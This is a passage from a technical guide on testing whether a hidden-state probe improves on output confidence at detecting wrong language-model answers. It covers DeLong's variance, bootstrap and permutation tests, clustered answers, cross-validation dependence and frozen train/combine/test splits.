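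The formula has an approximation sign because it omits a small part of the variance, corresponding to A(1 − A)/mn in Hanley and McNeil's formula for a single AUROC. It also uses placement values from a finite sample, whose variance is slightly too large. In *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, Brunner and Konietschke (2024) showed that, for a single AUROC without ties, the net effect is to overestimate the variance by [A(1 − A) − σ₊² − σ₋²]/mn. Here A is the true AUROC, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of the positives' and the negatives' true placement values (those that an unlimited number of opposite-class items would give).

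The bias is noticeable on eight items, where DeLong's method gives 0.0417 for the variance of the lift and an unbiased calculation gives 0.0295. But the bias has mn in its denominator, so it soon becomes negligible as the number of items grows. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* reports a simulated radiology study in which the estimated power was 0.107 with DeLong's variance estimate and 0.106 with an unbiased one.

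### What has to be true

The variance formula requires independent items. Several answers to the same question are usually similar, so counting them as separate items tends to make the standard error too small.

The detectors must also be fixed. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) stress in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* that DeLong's method compares two classifiers that were trained, frozen and then scored on separate test data. The standard error covers variation from drawing another test sample but not from retraining the probe, so the result applies only to that particular probe. The method can fail with cross-validated scores, or when a combined classifier contains the baseline and both were trained on the test items.

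Finally, the samples must be large enough for the lift to have an approximately normal distribution. Chen and colleagues checked this by applying the test to normally distributed scores simulated for two equally good detectors, with 20,000 trials per setting. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.5, 0.76 or 0.86, and their scores were either uncorrelated or had a correlation of 0.6. The true lift was always zero, so a sound test should find a significant difference in 5% of trials. DeLong's test did so in 4.5% to 5.3% of trials with 50 items per class, and in 4.4% to 5.4% across all settings, which included samples of 100 negatives and 200 positives.

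Advice varies on how large a language-model evaluation must be to use the normal approximation, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) considers the approximation good enough above about 100 questions, while *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it below a few hundred, including for paired comparisons. Both papers are mainly about average scores such as accuracy, so the simulations by Chen and colleagues are more relevant to a lift. They suggest that 50 items per class can be enough to keep false positives near 5%, but detecting a lift may take more. The simulations did not test AUROCs above 0.86 or classes smaller than 50, where the approximation is most likely to fail.

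### Where the method strains

When the AUROC is near 1, almost every placement value is 1, and the estimated variance comes from a handful of misranked items. If the sample contains too few of these items, the interval will be too narrow. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, simulated intervals for a single AUROC of about 0.9. With 20 items per class, the ordinary interval contained the true value in 89% of samples instead of the intended 95%.

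A common remedy is to calculate the interval for log(A/(1 − A)) and convert the limits back. This kept coverage at 95% to 96% when the two classes were the same size. It also prevents the limits from going above 1, whereas the ordinary interval for the probe's AUROC on the eight items would run from 0.48 to 1.14. But a lift can be negative, so the transformation cannot be applied to it directly. If both detectors rank every pair correctly, the estimated variance is zero. The R package pROC then reports a p-value of 1 and warns that it is misleading, because another sample could well contain errors.

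A comparison can be imprecise when one class is very small, even if the total number of questions looks adequate. Of Mittal and Mittal's 200 questions, Llama answered 12 correctly and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only 5. For Qwen, one of the two terms in the variance would be estimated from five differences. Adding wrong answers would do little to improve the precision of that term, because there would still be five right answers. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, since Student's t distribution gives 2.78 for an ordinary mean of five measurements. The same problem arises with a very accurate model, which gives hardly any wrong answers.

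Ties are common with output confidence. A score based on agreement among five resamples takes at most six values, and stated confidence tends to cluster on round numbers. DeLong's formula remains valid if each tied pair counts as half, although with few items its bias depends on the score distributions. In simulations with a five-point scale, Brunner and Konietschke found that a related estimator could overstate the variance by about 30% with ten items per class, but only by about 2% with 100.

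Ties affect how the lift should be interpreted more than they affect its standard error. If output confidence gives a hundred answers the same score and the probe orders them even slightly better than chance, the probe gains AUROC across the right–wrong pairs among them. Part of its lift may then come from its finer scale, and a confidence score with more possible values, such as log-probability, might do just as well.

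When two scores rank items almost identically, the test result depends on very few of them. For example, 100 positives and 100 negatives form 10,000 pairs. Suppose the probe and the baseline order only eight of those pairs differently. If the probe is right on all eight, and they involve sixteen different items, the lift is 0.0008, and DeLong's test gives z = 2.07 and p = 0.04. The lift is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice, and the normal approximation isn't very reliable with only eight disagreements. If the two scores rank every item identically, the lift and its standard error are both zero, so z is undefined. Robin, Hainard and colleagues set z to zero in this case in *R/delong.R*, the source code of pROC's test.

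### Running the test

The `roc.test` function in the R package pROC takes the labels and the two scores, and by default it compares whole AUROCs with DeLong's test. For a partial AUROC, which covers only a range of false-alarm rates, it uses resampling instead, because it doesn't support DeLong's test there. MedCalc can compare more than two scores at once. It first tests whether all the AUROCs could be equal and then compares them in pairs.

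Comparing every positive with every negative is slow on large samples. With 10,000 of each, there are 100 million pairs per detector. In 2014, Sun and Xu, whose software page is *ROC Analysis Tool Based on DeLong's Method* (2015), published a faster algorithm that uses ranks. An item's rank among all items minus its rank within its own class is the number of opposite-class items below it. On the probe's scores, W3 ranks fifth from the bottom among all eight items and second among the four wrong answers, so three right answers lie below it and its placement value is 3/4. Sorting 20,000 scores takes a fraction of a second. pROC and the Python package modelsight both use this algorithm.

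The most common mistake is to run the test unpaired. The pROC manual page *Compare two ROC curves* explains that, given two separately built ROC curves, pROC checks whether their labels match in value and order. If one file was sorted differently, the labels will usually not match and pROC will run an unpaired test. The output includes the phrase "two correlated ROC curves" if the test was paired.

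A mistake that is harder to notice occurs when both files list the wrong answers first but in different orders within each class. The labels match but the items don't, so the software subtracts the placement values of unrelated items. The lift is still correct, but the standard error loses most of the benefit of pairing. modelsight's fast function expects the positives first, so users must reorder both sets of scores in the same way. Keeping an item identifier and both scores in one table prevents the mismatch.

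Forgetting to reverse the sign of output confidence produces a larger error. On the eight items, the risk score's AUROC falls from 0.6875 to 0.3125, and the lift grows from 0.125 to 0.5. The correlation between the detectors also changes sign, which raises the standard error to 0.339, but z still rises from 0.61 to 1.48. pROC warns if the two curves have different directions but still runs the test. An AUROC well below 0.5 usually indicates this mistake, but some scores do rank backwards, as the answer margin did in one of Villuri and colleagues' lettered tasks. The direction should then come from the training data, because choosing it on the test items leaks information about their labels into the baseline.

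## Bootstrap and permutation tests, and items that are not independent

DeLong's formula for the variance of a lift only covers whole AUROCs measured on independent items. That excludes many evaluations, such as one that compares how many errors two detectors catch at a 10% false-alarm rate, or one whose benchmark contains ten answers to every question. The bootstrap can handle both because it estimates the variance by simulation instead of a formula, but it still needs plenty of independent data to work well.

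### Resampling the items

To see how much a lift varies by chance, a researcher would ideally collect thousands of new test sets. The bootstrap treats the one available test set as if it were the population and draws new test sets from it:

1. Put each item's label and its two scores in one row of a table.
2. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the original. Some items will appear several times, and in a large test set about 37% won't appear at all.
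3. Calculate both AUROCs on the new table and record the lift.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Sort the recorded lifts. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Each row contains both scores, so the comparison stays paired. Drawing separate items for each detector would lose the precision that pairing brings.

The eight-item example is small enough to list every possible resample. Each resample has four wrong and four right answers, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 equally likely draws. The standard deviation of the lift over all of them is 0.195, close to DeLong's standard error of 0.204. The percentile interval is −0.25 to 0.56, and DeLong's is −0.28 to 0.53.

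A realistic test set has too many possible resamples to list, so the researcher draws some at random, which adds simulation noise. With 1,000 resamples, each end of the interval varies from run to run by about 8% of a standard error, and with 10,000 by about 3%. More resamples reduce this noise but add no new data. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) makes the same point about its 10,000 resamples, which still give wide intervals on a test set of only 45 questions. The number of resamples also limits how small a p-value can be. *The First Token Knows* used 1,000, so where none of them favoured the baseline, it could report only that p was below about 0.001.

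On a large set of independent items, the bootstrap and DeLong's method give nearly the same standard error, and DeLong's is faster. The bootstrap is more useful for measures without a convenient formula, such as a partial AUROC, a difference in Brier scores, or the share of errors caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the threshold for that rate comes from the test data, each resample needs its own threshold, because the threshold also varies from sample to sample.

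Like DeLong's method, the bootstrap requires both detectors to be fixed in advance. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting invented answers, gives an AUROC of 0.595 for stated confidence on the question set TruthfulQA, with a bootstrap interval from 0.512 to 0.669. The resampling did not regenerate the answers, relabel them or refit the detectors, so the interval leaves out variation from all three steps.

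### Choosing the interval and the resampling scheme

Percentile intervals can be inaccurate when the resampled values are skewed or not centred on the original estimate. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval adjusts for both problems by using different percentiles. It chooses them based on the share of resampled values below the original estimate and on skewness, which the software estimates by leaving out one item at a time.

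Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, compared these intervals in simulations of proportions such as recall, the share of positives a classifier catches. When the true proportion was 0.95, the percentile interval rarely reached 95% coverage with up to 250 items. BCa had better coverage but still failed when the sample was small and the proportion high. Both intervals should be more reliable for a lift than for a recall of 0.95, because a lift averages over many pairs and is usually far from its limits of −1 and 1. If the two intervals differ noticeably for a lift, the test set is probably too small for either.

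The resampling can also be stratified, which draws right and wrong answers separately to keep the number of each fixed, or unstratified, which lets those numbers vary. pROC stratifies by default. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared a model's check of its own answer with average log-probability, and discarded any resample that contained only right or only wrong answers. Unstratified resampling requires this because AUROC is undefined without both classes. Mittal and Mittal's Qwen model answered 5 of 200 questions correctly, so about 0.6% of unstratified resamples would contain no right answers, and many more would contain only one or two. Stratifying puts five right answers in every resample, but they are still drawn from the same five. With dozens of items in each class, stratifying makes little difference.

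Recent work on language-model evaluations has criticised both normal approximations and the bootstrap. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the normal 95% interval for accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap interval also contained it less than 95% of the time. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and the accompanying software reports no statistics below 15.

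Both papers are mostly about averages and proportions, so their figures and some of the alternatives they recommend, such as the Wilson interval for a proportion, don't carry over directly to a lift. But resampling can't supply rare items that a small sample lacks, whatever the measure. pROC's bootstrap test still relies on the normal approximation, because it divides the lift by the standard deviation of the resampled lifts and compares the result with a normal distribution.

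### Swapping the two scores

A permutation test asks how often a lift this large would arise if the two detectors were interchangeable. The researcher flips a coin for each item and, on heads, swaps the probe's score with the baseline's. The next step is to recalculate the lift and repeat the whole process B times. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* describes this procedure for paired predictions and counts the original data as one of the arrangements. For a two-sided test of a lift, that gives

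p = (1 + number of swapped lifts at least as far from zero as the real one) / (B + 1)

The scores must be on a common scale before any swapping. A probe's output lies between 0 and 1, but a negative log-probability might be anywhere from 0 to 50, and mixing the two would ruin both rankings. Replacing each detector's scores with their ranks among all items gives them a common scale without changing either AUROC. Braun and Alonzo (2008), in *A modified sign test for comparing paired ROC curves*, instead shuffle the class labels separately within each detector, so scores from different detectors never mix.

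In the eight-item example, the two detectors give W1, R1 and R4 the same ranks, so swapping the detectors' ranks on those items changes nothing. The other five items allow 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, and in 18 of them the lift is at least 0.125 in either direction. The p-value is 18/32, or 0.56, compared with 0.54 from DeLong's test.

The null hypothesis is stronger than equal AUROC. It requires that, within each class, any pair of ranks (probe, baseline) be as likely as the same pair reversed, which implies that the two detectors have identical ROC curves. Detectors with quite different ROC curves can have the same AUROC, so a small p-value could in principle reflect a difference between the curves when the true lift is zero.

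How much this matters depends on what the test calculates after each swap. Hossain and Sumi (2013), in *Comparing Two Diagnostic Processes*, simulated pairs of detectors with equal AUROCs but crossing curves. A test by Venkatraman and Begg, which measures the gap between the whole curves, found a significant difference in 46% of trials when both AUROCs were 0.70, the correlation was 0.5 and each class had 80 items. The curves did differ, but this result is not evidence of a lift. A test by Bandos and colleagues, which swaps scores in the same way but calculates the difference in AUROC, found a significant difference in only 4.1% of trials. Its rate stayed between 4.1% and 6.5% in all the crossing-curve settings, so the stricter null hypothesis did little harm there.

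Hossain and Sumi always used classes of equal size, so their results may not hold in an unbalanced evaluation. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) shows that in a related problem, comparing one model's AUROC between two separate groups, a plain permutation test can fail when the groups have different shares of positives. Dividing the AUROC difference by its standard error, re-estimated after every shuffle, makes the test valid for equal AUROC in large samples.

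Permutation tests are most useful with small samples. Hossain and Sumi ran trials with 20 items per class and equally good detectors whose ROC curves did not cross. DeLong's test gave false positives in 4.4% to 7.4% of trials, and the permutation test by Bandos and colleagues did so in 3.0% to 6.5%. DeLong's test usually had slightly more power. A permutation test gives a p-value but no interval for the lift, so a researcher still needs DeLong's method or the bootstrap to estimate how large the lift might be.

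### When items come in clusters

As described so far, these methods all treat items as independent. Ten sampled answers to one question are not independent, because a model that gets the question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. The same applies to paraphrases of a question, problems generated from one template, and steps taken by an AI agent within one task. An agent that misreads its instructions at step 3 may make twenty related errors afterwards.

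The cost depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Suppose that every cluster has k items, each with variance σ², and that any two items in a cluster have correlation ρ. The variance of the cluster's sum includes k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so it equals kσ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]. With independent items it would be kσ². The ratio is the design effect:

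design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Leslie Kish introduced this into survey sampling in 1965, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommended clustered standard errors for language-model evaluations in 2024. Take 200 questions with 10 answers each and ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 2,000 answers provide as much information as 2,000/3.7, or about 541, independent ones. The correct standard error is √3.7, or 1.92, times the one that ignores clustering. Sampling more answers soon stops helping:

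| Answers per question | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 308 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 541 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 597 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 651 |

The limit is 200/0.3, or 667, no matter how many answers the researcher samples. Doubling the number of questions to 400, with 10 answers each, would give 1,081.

The formula assumes clusters of similar size. When sizes vary a lot, k should be the sum of the squared sizes divided by the total number of items. If nine agent runs have 10 steps each and a tenth run has 110, the average is 20 steps per run, but k is 65.

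Clustering can also be mild. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked language models from 1,200 comparisons of research proposals, six from each of 200 contexts. Resampling contexts instead of comparisons widened its intervals by 11% to 27%, which implies a design effect of 1.2 to 1.6 and a ρ of roughly 0.05 to 0.12.

### Which correlation matters for a lift

For a lift, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the items' differences in placement value. The correlation in whether the answers are right can be a poor guide to it. A model may get all ten answers to a hard question wrong, but if both detectors rank those answers equally well, the differences are near zero and the question adds little variance. If the probe detects a kind of question on which output confidence fails, it gains on all ten answers to such a question, and ρ is high.

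Nancy Obuchowski extended DeLong's method to clusters in 1997. For each cluster, add up (difference − lift)/m over its positive items and (difference − lift)/n over its negative items, and call the total h. Then

Var(lift) ≈ sum of h² over all clusters

apart from corrections that are close to 1 when there are many clusters. Suppose that W2 and R3, which account for most of the probe's advantage in the eight-item example, were answers to the same question. Each contributes (0.5 − 0.125)/4 = 0.094. As separate items they add 2 × 0.094² to the variance, but as a cluster they add (2 × 0.094)², twice as much. The standard error of the lift rises by about a quarter.

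Clustering can also reduce the variance. If the probe overestimates the risk for every answer to a question, it gains on the wrong answers and loses on the right ones, so these contributions partly cancel within h. This is another reason to calculate the clustered variance directly instead of applying a single ρ.

*ROC analysis of clustered data with R*, a guide to software for Obuchowski's method, compares two readers who rated 65 arteries from 36 patients. Their AUROCs differ by 0.0014, with an interval from −0.0115 to 0.0143. To use the same software for a probe, a researcher would enter each question as a patient and its answers as that patient's arteries.

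To run a cluster bootstrap, the researcher draws whole questions in step 2 and keeps all the answers to each one, which requires no new formula. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this with repeated answers. In a permutation test, one coin flip per question similarly decides whether to swap the two methods' scores on all its answers. The cluster should be the largest unit whose members share something that affects the result. If an evaluation has five paraphrases of each question and ten answers to each paraphrase, the cluster is the original question with its fifty answers.

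Rutter (1999), in *Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques*, tested the cluster bootstrap on differences in AUROC. In simulations with 100 or 500 patients and 4 or 15 body sites per patient, the percentile intervals for a single reader had coverage of 93.9% to 95.0%, and Obuchowski's method had 93.2% to 95.2%. Rutter also compared two ways of imaging leg vessels in 96 patients with up to 15 vessel segments each, and found a difference of 0.005, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.044. Many patients had both blocked and open segments, so Rutter could not stratify by segment and instead stratified patients by whether they had any disease. The same problem arises in probe evaluations when a question has both right and wrong answers.

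Whether to cluster by question depends on the claim. If the claim is only about the 200 questions in the benchmark, those questions are the whole population, and only the sampled answers vary. Most claims about probes are meant to hold for new questions, so testing them requires resampling questions.

### Too few clusters

A cluster bootstrap estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample, and a sample of only a few may easily miss unusual ones. With k clusters, its estimate of the variance of a mean is on average (k − 1)/k of the true value, which is 20% too low for five clusters. The percentile interval also doesn't allow for uncertainty in the variance itself. Student's t distribution does, and for ten clusters it raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.26.

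Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from varying numbers of templates and checked how often the 95% interval for a model's accuracy contained its accuracy on the full pool:

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, templates resampled |
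|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

Resampling templates greatly improves coverage, but coverage is still too low with ten templates. These problems had a ρ of about 0.74, but coverage can also be too low with a small ρ when there are very few clusters. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the typical ρ was only 0.03. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two repositories, the cluster bootstrap had 53% coverage. With one repository, it had 0% coverage because every resample was identical and the interval had no width.

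There is no sharp minimum number of clusters. *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with misleading context, includes a model in its statistical inference only when there are at least 20 clusters. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) has 154 test cases in one comparison but only 24 source tables to resample, and Villuri and colleagues have 30 logical structures. Neither number of clusters is far above 20. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than 20 people, about 30 texts per person and a ρ near 0.1, the ordinary cluster bootstrap for a proportion of 0.9 had less than 90% coverage.

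Anglin improved coverage by adding an artificial person with one success and one failure, and by resampling both people and the texts within each person. With 20 people, coverage was 91.7% with the first change alone and 94.7% with both. Resampling at both levels made the intervals too wide when people had only about three texts each. The artificial person works for proportions but has no obvious equivalent for a lift. The t multiplier, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters, is easy to apply to Obuchowski's standard error. With five clusters, a permutation test has only 32 possible arrangements, so its two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625, however large the lift.

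Qiu used results from outside the evaluation to estimate ρ and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the maths problems drawn from 50 or fewer templates, and to 94% or 95% on the programming tasks. To do the same for a lift, a researcher would need a pilot study with the same two detectors and enough questions to estimate the correlation between their placement-value differences.

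## Training the probe without spoiling the test

Resampling questions accounts for how the lift might vary with a different benchmark, but not for how the probe might vary with a different training set. An interval should include that second source of variation if the claim is about the method that produced the probe rather than about one trained probe.

### One probe or a recipe

Suppose a company trains a probe on 400 labelled answers, freezes its weights and builds it into a product. The company needs to know how well this probe will do on new answers, so the relevant uncertainty comes from the choice of test items. A researcher who writes that linear probes beat token entropy is making a broader claim about a training procedure: the layer, the type of classifier, the penalty and the number of labels. Other people who follow that procedure will label their own 400 answers and get different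 weights.

Chen and colleagues write Aᵣ for the true AUROC of a classifier trained on one particular training set r. The performance of a training recipe is the average of Aᵣ over all training sets of the same size. DeLong's test compares the Aᵣ of two frozen classifiers. A recipe's average performance usually rises with the size of the training set, sometimes steeply. In *Before the Choice* (2026), where activations have 5,376 dimensions, a control probe's score rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 cases to 421 and 852. A recipe that loses to output confidence with 200 training labels may therefore beat it with 1,000.

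Results also vary with the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, such as a neural network's initial weights. The seed hardly affects a logistic regression with a penalty, which has a single best solution, unless it also determines the data split.

| Claim | Test items | Training items | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| This trained probe beats output confidence | include | leave out | leave out |
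| Probes trained on this training set beat it on average | include | leave out | include |
| The recipe beats it with this many labels | include | include | include |

### Why training scores are worthless

A linear probe on d activations has d + 1 adjustable parameters, including the constant. Requiring a specific output for each of N training items, say +1 for wrong answers and −1 for right ones, gives N linear equations. If N is at most d + 1 and no equation is redundant, they have a solution whatever the labels are, so a probe trained without a penalty can reach a training AUROC of 1 even on random labels. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that when N is 2(d + 1), a linear rule can still separate the two classes for half of all possible labellings. For 3,584 activations, that is 7,170 answers.

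Real activations are also easy to separate. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the training data perfectly separable at 152 of the 168 layers they checked across several datasets. On the Common dataset, it was perfectly separable at 24 of 28 layers, but average test accuracy over layers was only about 62% to 74%, depending on the language model and the training method.

When the labels are separable, larger weights always improve the fit, so training without a penalty on large weights has no finite solution. Gao and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength on validation data, which raised test accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.1 percentage points over a fixed penalty. Using fewer dimensions can also help. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compressed GPT-2's activations before training a probe, and its AUROC was 0.76 with three dimensions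 but 0.62 with 32.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses nested cross-validation so that the items a probe scores don't influence its weights or penalty. For each of five folds, it tries eight penalties by cross-validation within the other four, picks the one with the highest average AUROC, and retrains the probe on all four before scoring the held-out fold.

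### Why cross-validation misleads the usual tests

Cross-validation gives a fair estimate of a recipe's lift because no probe scores an item it trained on. The standard error is harder to estimate because the training sets overlap. In 10-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their items, so a sample that happens to suit the probe will tend to suit it in every fold.

The design effect applies to folds as well as to clusters, so for J fold results with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

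true variance = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

but an ordinary t-test, which treats the results as independent, on average estimates

estimated variance = σ² × (1 − ρ) / J

With ten folds and a ρ of 0.1, the true standard error is 1.45 times the estimated one. If the fold results are normally distributed, about 15% of tests on equally good recipes will then be significant. Repeating the whole procedure 30 times with new folds gives 300 results. Adding repeats shrinks the estimated variance of the mean towards zero, but the true variance cannot fall below ρσ². If ρ is still 0.1, the false-positive rate rises to about 74%.

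In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 210 studies in high-impact journals that compared models by applying a clearly described statistical test to cross-validation results. Of these, 204 (97%) ignored the dependence between folds. This mistake was no less common in journals with stricter policies or in studies that shared their data or code.

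Zeng and colleagues measured the effect by making two copies of a dataset and independently shuffling the same share of labels in each. They trained the same algorithm on both copies, so the models had equal expected performance and any significant difference was a false positive. On a dataset of forest types, DeLong's test gave 21% false positives after one 10-fold run and 77% after 30 repetitions. A paired t-test on the fold averages gave 13% and 72%. DeLong's test may do worse because it treats every item as independent, although the same trained model scores all items in a fold.

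A normal test would give a false-positive rate of 21% if the true standard error were about 1.6 times the reported one. That factor may differ for probes. It could be smaller because a probe and its baseline learn from the same labels, whereas the two models in the simulation learned from differently corrupted ones. It could also be larger because a probe with thousands of weights is likely to vary much more between training sets than a baseline with three.

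The easiest remedy is the corrected resampled t-test, which replaces 1/J in the ordinary formula with 1/J + (test items per fold)/(training items per fold). For one 10-fold run, this raises the standard error by 45%. The test assumes that ρ equals the share of the data in each test fold. In the main simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the test's false-positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of five-fold scenarios and 44% of ten-fold scenarios. This problem did not appear in a second simulation design.

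Zeng and colleagues propose estimating the correlation instead of assuming it. An ordinary cross-validation run can't do this, because its results provide only a mean and a spread, from which σ² and ρ cannot both be recovered. Their split-half test, SHARP, works as follows:

1. Divide the items at random into halves A and B.
2. Run a separate cross-validation inside each half and average the lift over its folds. The two averages are independent because the halves share no items.
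3. Repeat with new random halves, for example 60 times with five folds.
4. Estimate σ², now the variance of one half's average, and ρ, the correlation between averages from different repetitions. The independent pairs make it possible to separate the two.

With J repetitions, the variance of the overall average lift is

σ² × [1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J]

More repetitions shrink only the first term, so they cannot make the result look more certain than it is. SHARP kept the false positive rate near or below 5% in nearly all of the 420 scenarios, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference about 96% of the time.

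With five folds, SHARP trains each model on 40% of the data instead of 80%, so 300 labels leave only 120 for training. The smaller training set will probably hurt a probe more than a simple baseline, and SHARP could miss a lift that the full training set would produce. Zeng and colleagues consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative for small samples.

### Pooled out-of-fold scores

Many probe studies pool the out-of-fold scores into one AUROC. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* pools scores for 1,319 maths questions and reports 0.773 ± 0.007 for Llama 3.1 8B. The 0.007 is the standard deviation of the AUROC across the five folds, not a standard error for the pooled AUROC. We also can't use it to calculate a confidence interval for the probe's lift over output confidence.

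*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) calculates intervals for the difference between the probe's score and the baseline's. It resamples whole tasks and describes the intervals as reflecting variation between tasks. The intervals support claims about these trained probes better than claims about the training method, because the procedure does not retrain the probes on each resample.

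An interval that is too narrow matters most when it only just excludes zero. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* averages the lift over three repetitions of 5-fold cross-validation, and it also describes no retraining when it resamples. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states to Llama's fullest output baseline gave a lift of 0.039, with an interval from 0.026 to 0.052. That interval would still exclude zero if the standard error were three times as large. Villuri and colleagues' interval for their 4-billion-parameter model started at 0.001, and it would include zero if the standard error were a fifth larger. Zeng and colleagues point out that a finding can still be true when the test behind it is invalid.

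Changing the seed doesn't solve the problem if it only re-splits the same data. Cho and colleagues compared probes with token entropy using paired t-tests over three seeds, but each seed re-split the same questions. The three results share most of their data, so they are not independent replications.

Pooling can also distort the AUROC itself, because each fold's scores come from a different probe. Suppose items are left out one at a time, and a useless classifier scores each one with the share of positives in its training set. Leaving out a positive lowers that share, so every positive scores lower than every negative and the pooled AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. Real folds are larger and the effect is usually small, especially if each fold has the same share of positives. Calculating the AUROC within each fold and averaging the results avoids the problem. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026)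 also chooses the best layer on the same scores, and neither method removes the bias this causes.

### The dispute over added value

Testing whether a probe adds to output confidence means comparing two nested models, one that uses output confidence and one that uses both output confidence and the probe's score. Medical researchers do the same when they test whether a new blood marker improves on age, smoking and other known risk factors. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, noticed that such studies often reported conflicting results for the same marker. In one study, a new marker was a significant predictor in the regression (p = 0.03), but the rise in AUROC from adding it, from 0.773 to 0.783, was not significant.

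Vickers and colleagues simulated 500 patients with an established predictor and a new one. They fitted a logistic regression with and without the new predictor, then applied two kinds of test. The likelihood-ratio test asks how much the new predictor improves the fit:

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with it − log-likelihood without it)

For one added predictor, a likelihood-ratio statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Vickers and colleagues also ran DeLong's test on the two models' predictions for the same 500 patients. When the new predictor was useless, the likelihood-ratio test was significant in 4.3% to 5.9% of trials, close to the intended 5%, while DeLong's test was significant in at most 0.6%. When each predictor was 0.3 standard deviations higher in patients with the disease and the two were uncorrelated, the likelihood-ratio test had 91% power and DeLong's test had 36%. They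 concluded that comparing AUROCs has "vastly inferior statistical properties" and that researchers should use the regression test alone.

Chen and colleagues replied that the simulation had misused DeLong's test, which requires frozen models and independent test data. The simulation retrained both models in every trial and evaluated them on their own training data. On training data, adding a useless predictor nearly always raises the AUROC a little. *Evaluation of an optimal receiver operating characteristic procedure*, a commentary on a method for genetic data, explains that if both models are optimal, the larger one's AUROC on the same data must be at least as high as the smaller one's. The difference then can't follow the normal distribution around zero that DeLong's test assumes.

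Chen and colleagues also showed that AUROC itself did not cause the problem. They used an F test that compares the AUROCs two linear models would have with unlimited training data, assuming normally distributed predictors. Its false-positive rate was 4.8% to 5.2%, and with 180 patients its power was 85%, against 86% for the likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood-ratio test had a false-positive rate of 10% with 90 patients and 16 predictors.

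The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vickers and colleagues suspected that reusing the training data had caused the problem, and they called for cross-validated or external data when describing AUROCs. But even with fresh data, DeLong's test would have less power than the regression test. In their example, the true AUROC rises only from 0.584 to 0.618, so even with ideal weights and 500 new test patients, DeLong's test has just under 40% power by a normal approximation. The new predictor's association with the disease is clear in the regression, but its effect on the ranking is small and hard to measure. Chen and colleagues argue that the power of the two tests isn't comparable because they test different hypotheses.

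### Freezing both classifiers

This procedure gives a valid test of the combined lift:

1. Divide the questions into a training set, a combination set and a test set, keeping all answers to a question together.
2. Train the probe on the training set, using cross-validation within it to choose the penalty.
3. Score the combination set with the probe. On that set, fit one logistic regression to output confidence alone and another to output confidence plus the probe's score.
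4. Freeze the probe and both regressions. Score the test set once and compare the two AUROCs with DeLong's test, or with a cluster bootstrap if there are several answers per question.

Combining the probe with output confidence requires separate data, because the probe looks nearly perfect on its own training items. A regression fitted on those items would give the probe almost all the weight. The combination set can be fairly small, since the regressions have only a few weights. With 1,000 questions, a researcher might use 500 for training, 100 for the combination and 400 for the test. A baseline with many features should also train on the first 500, so that it learns from the same labels as the probe.

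If labels are too scarce for a separate combination set, out-of-fold scores from the training set can replace it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* fits its combining classifier this way, using scores for each item from models that did not train on it. The test items must still play no part in the fitting.

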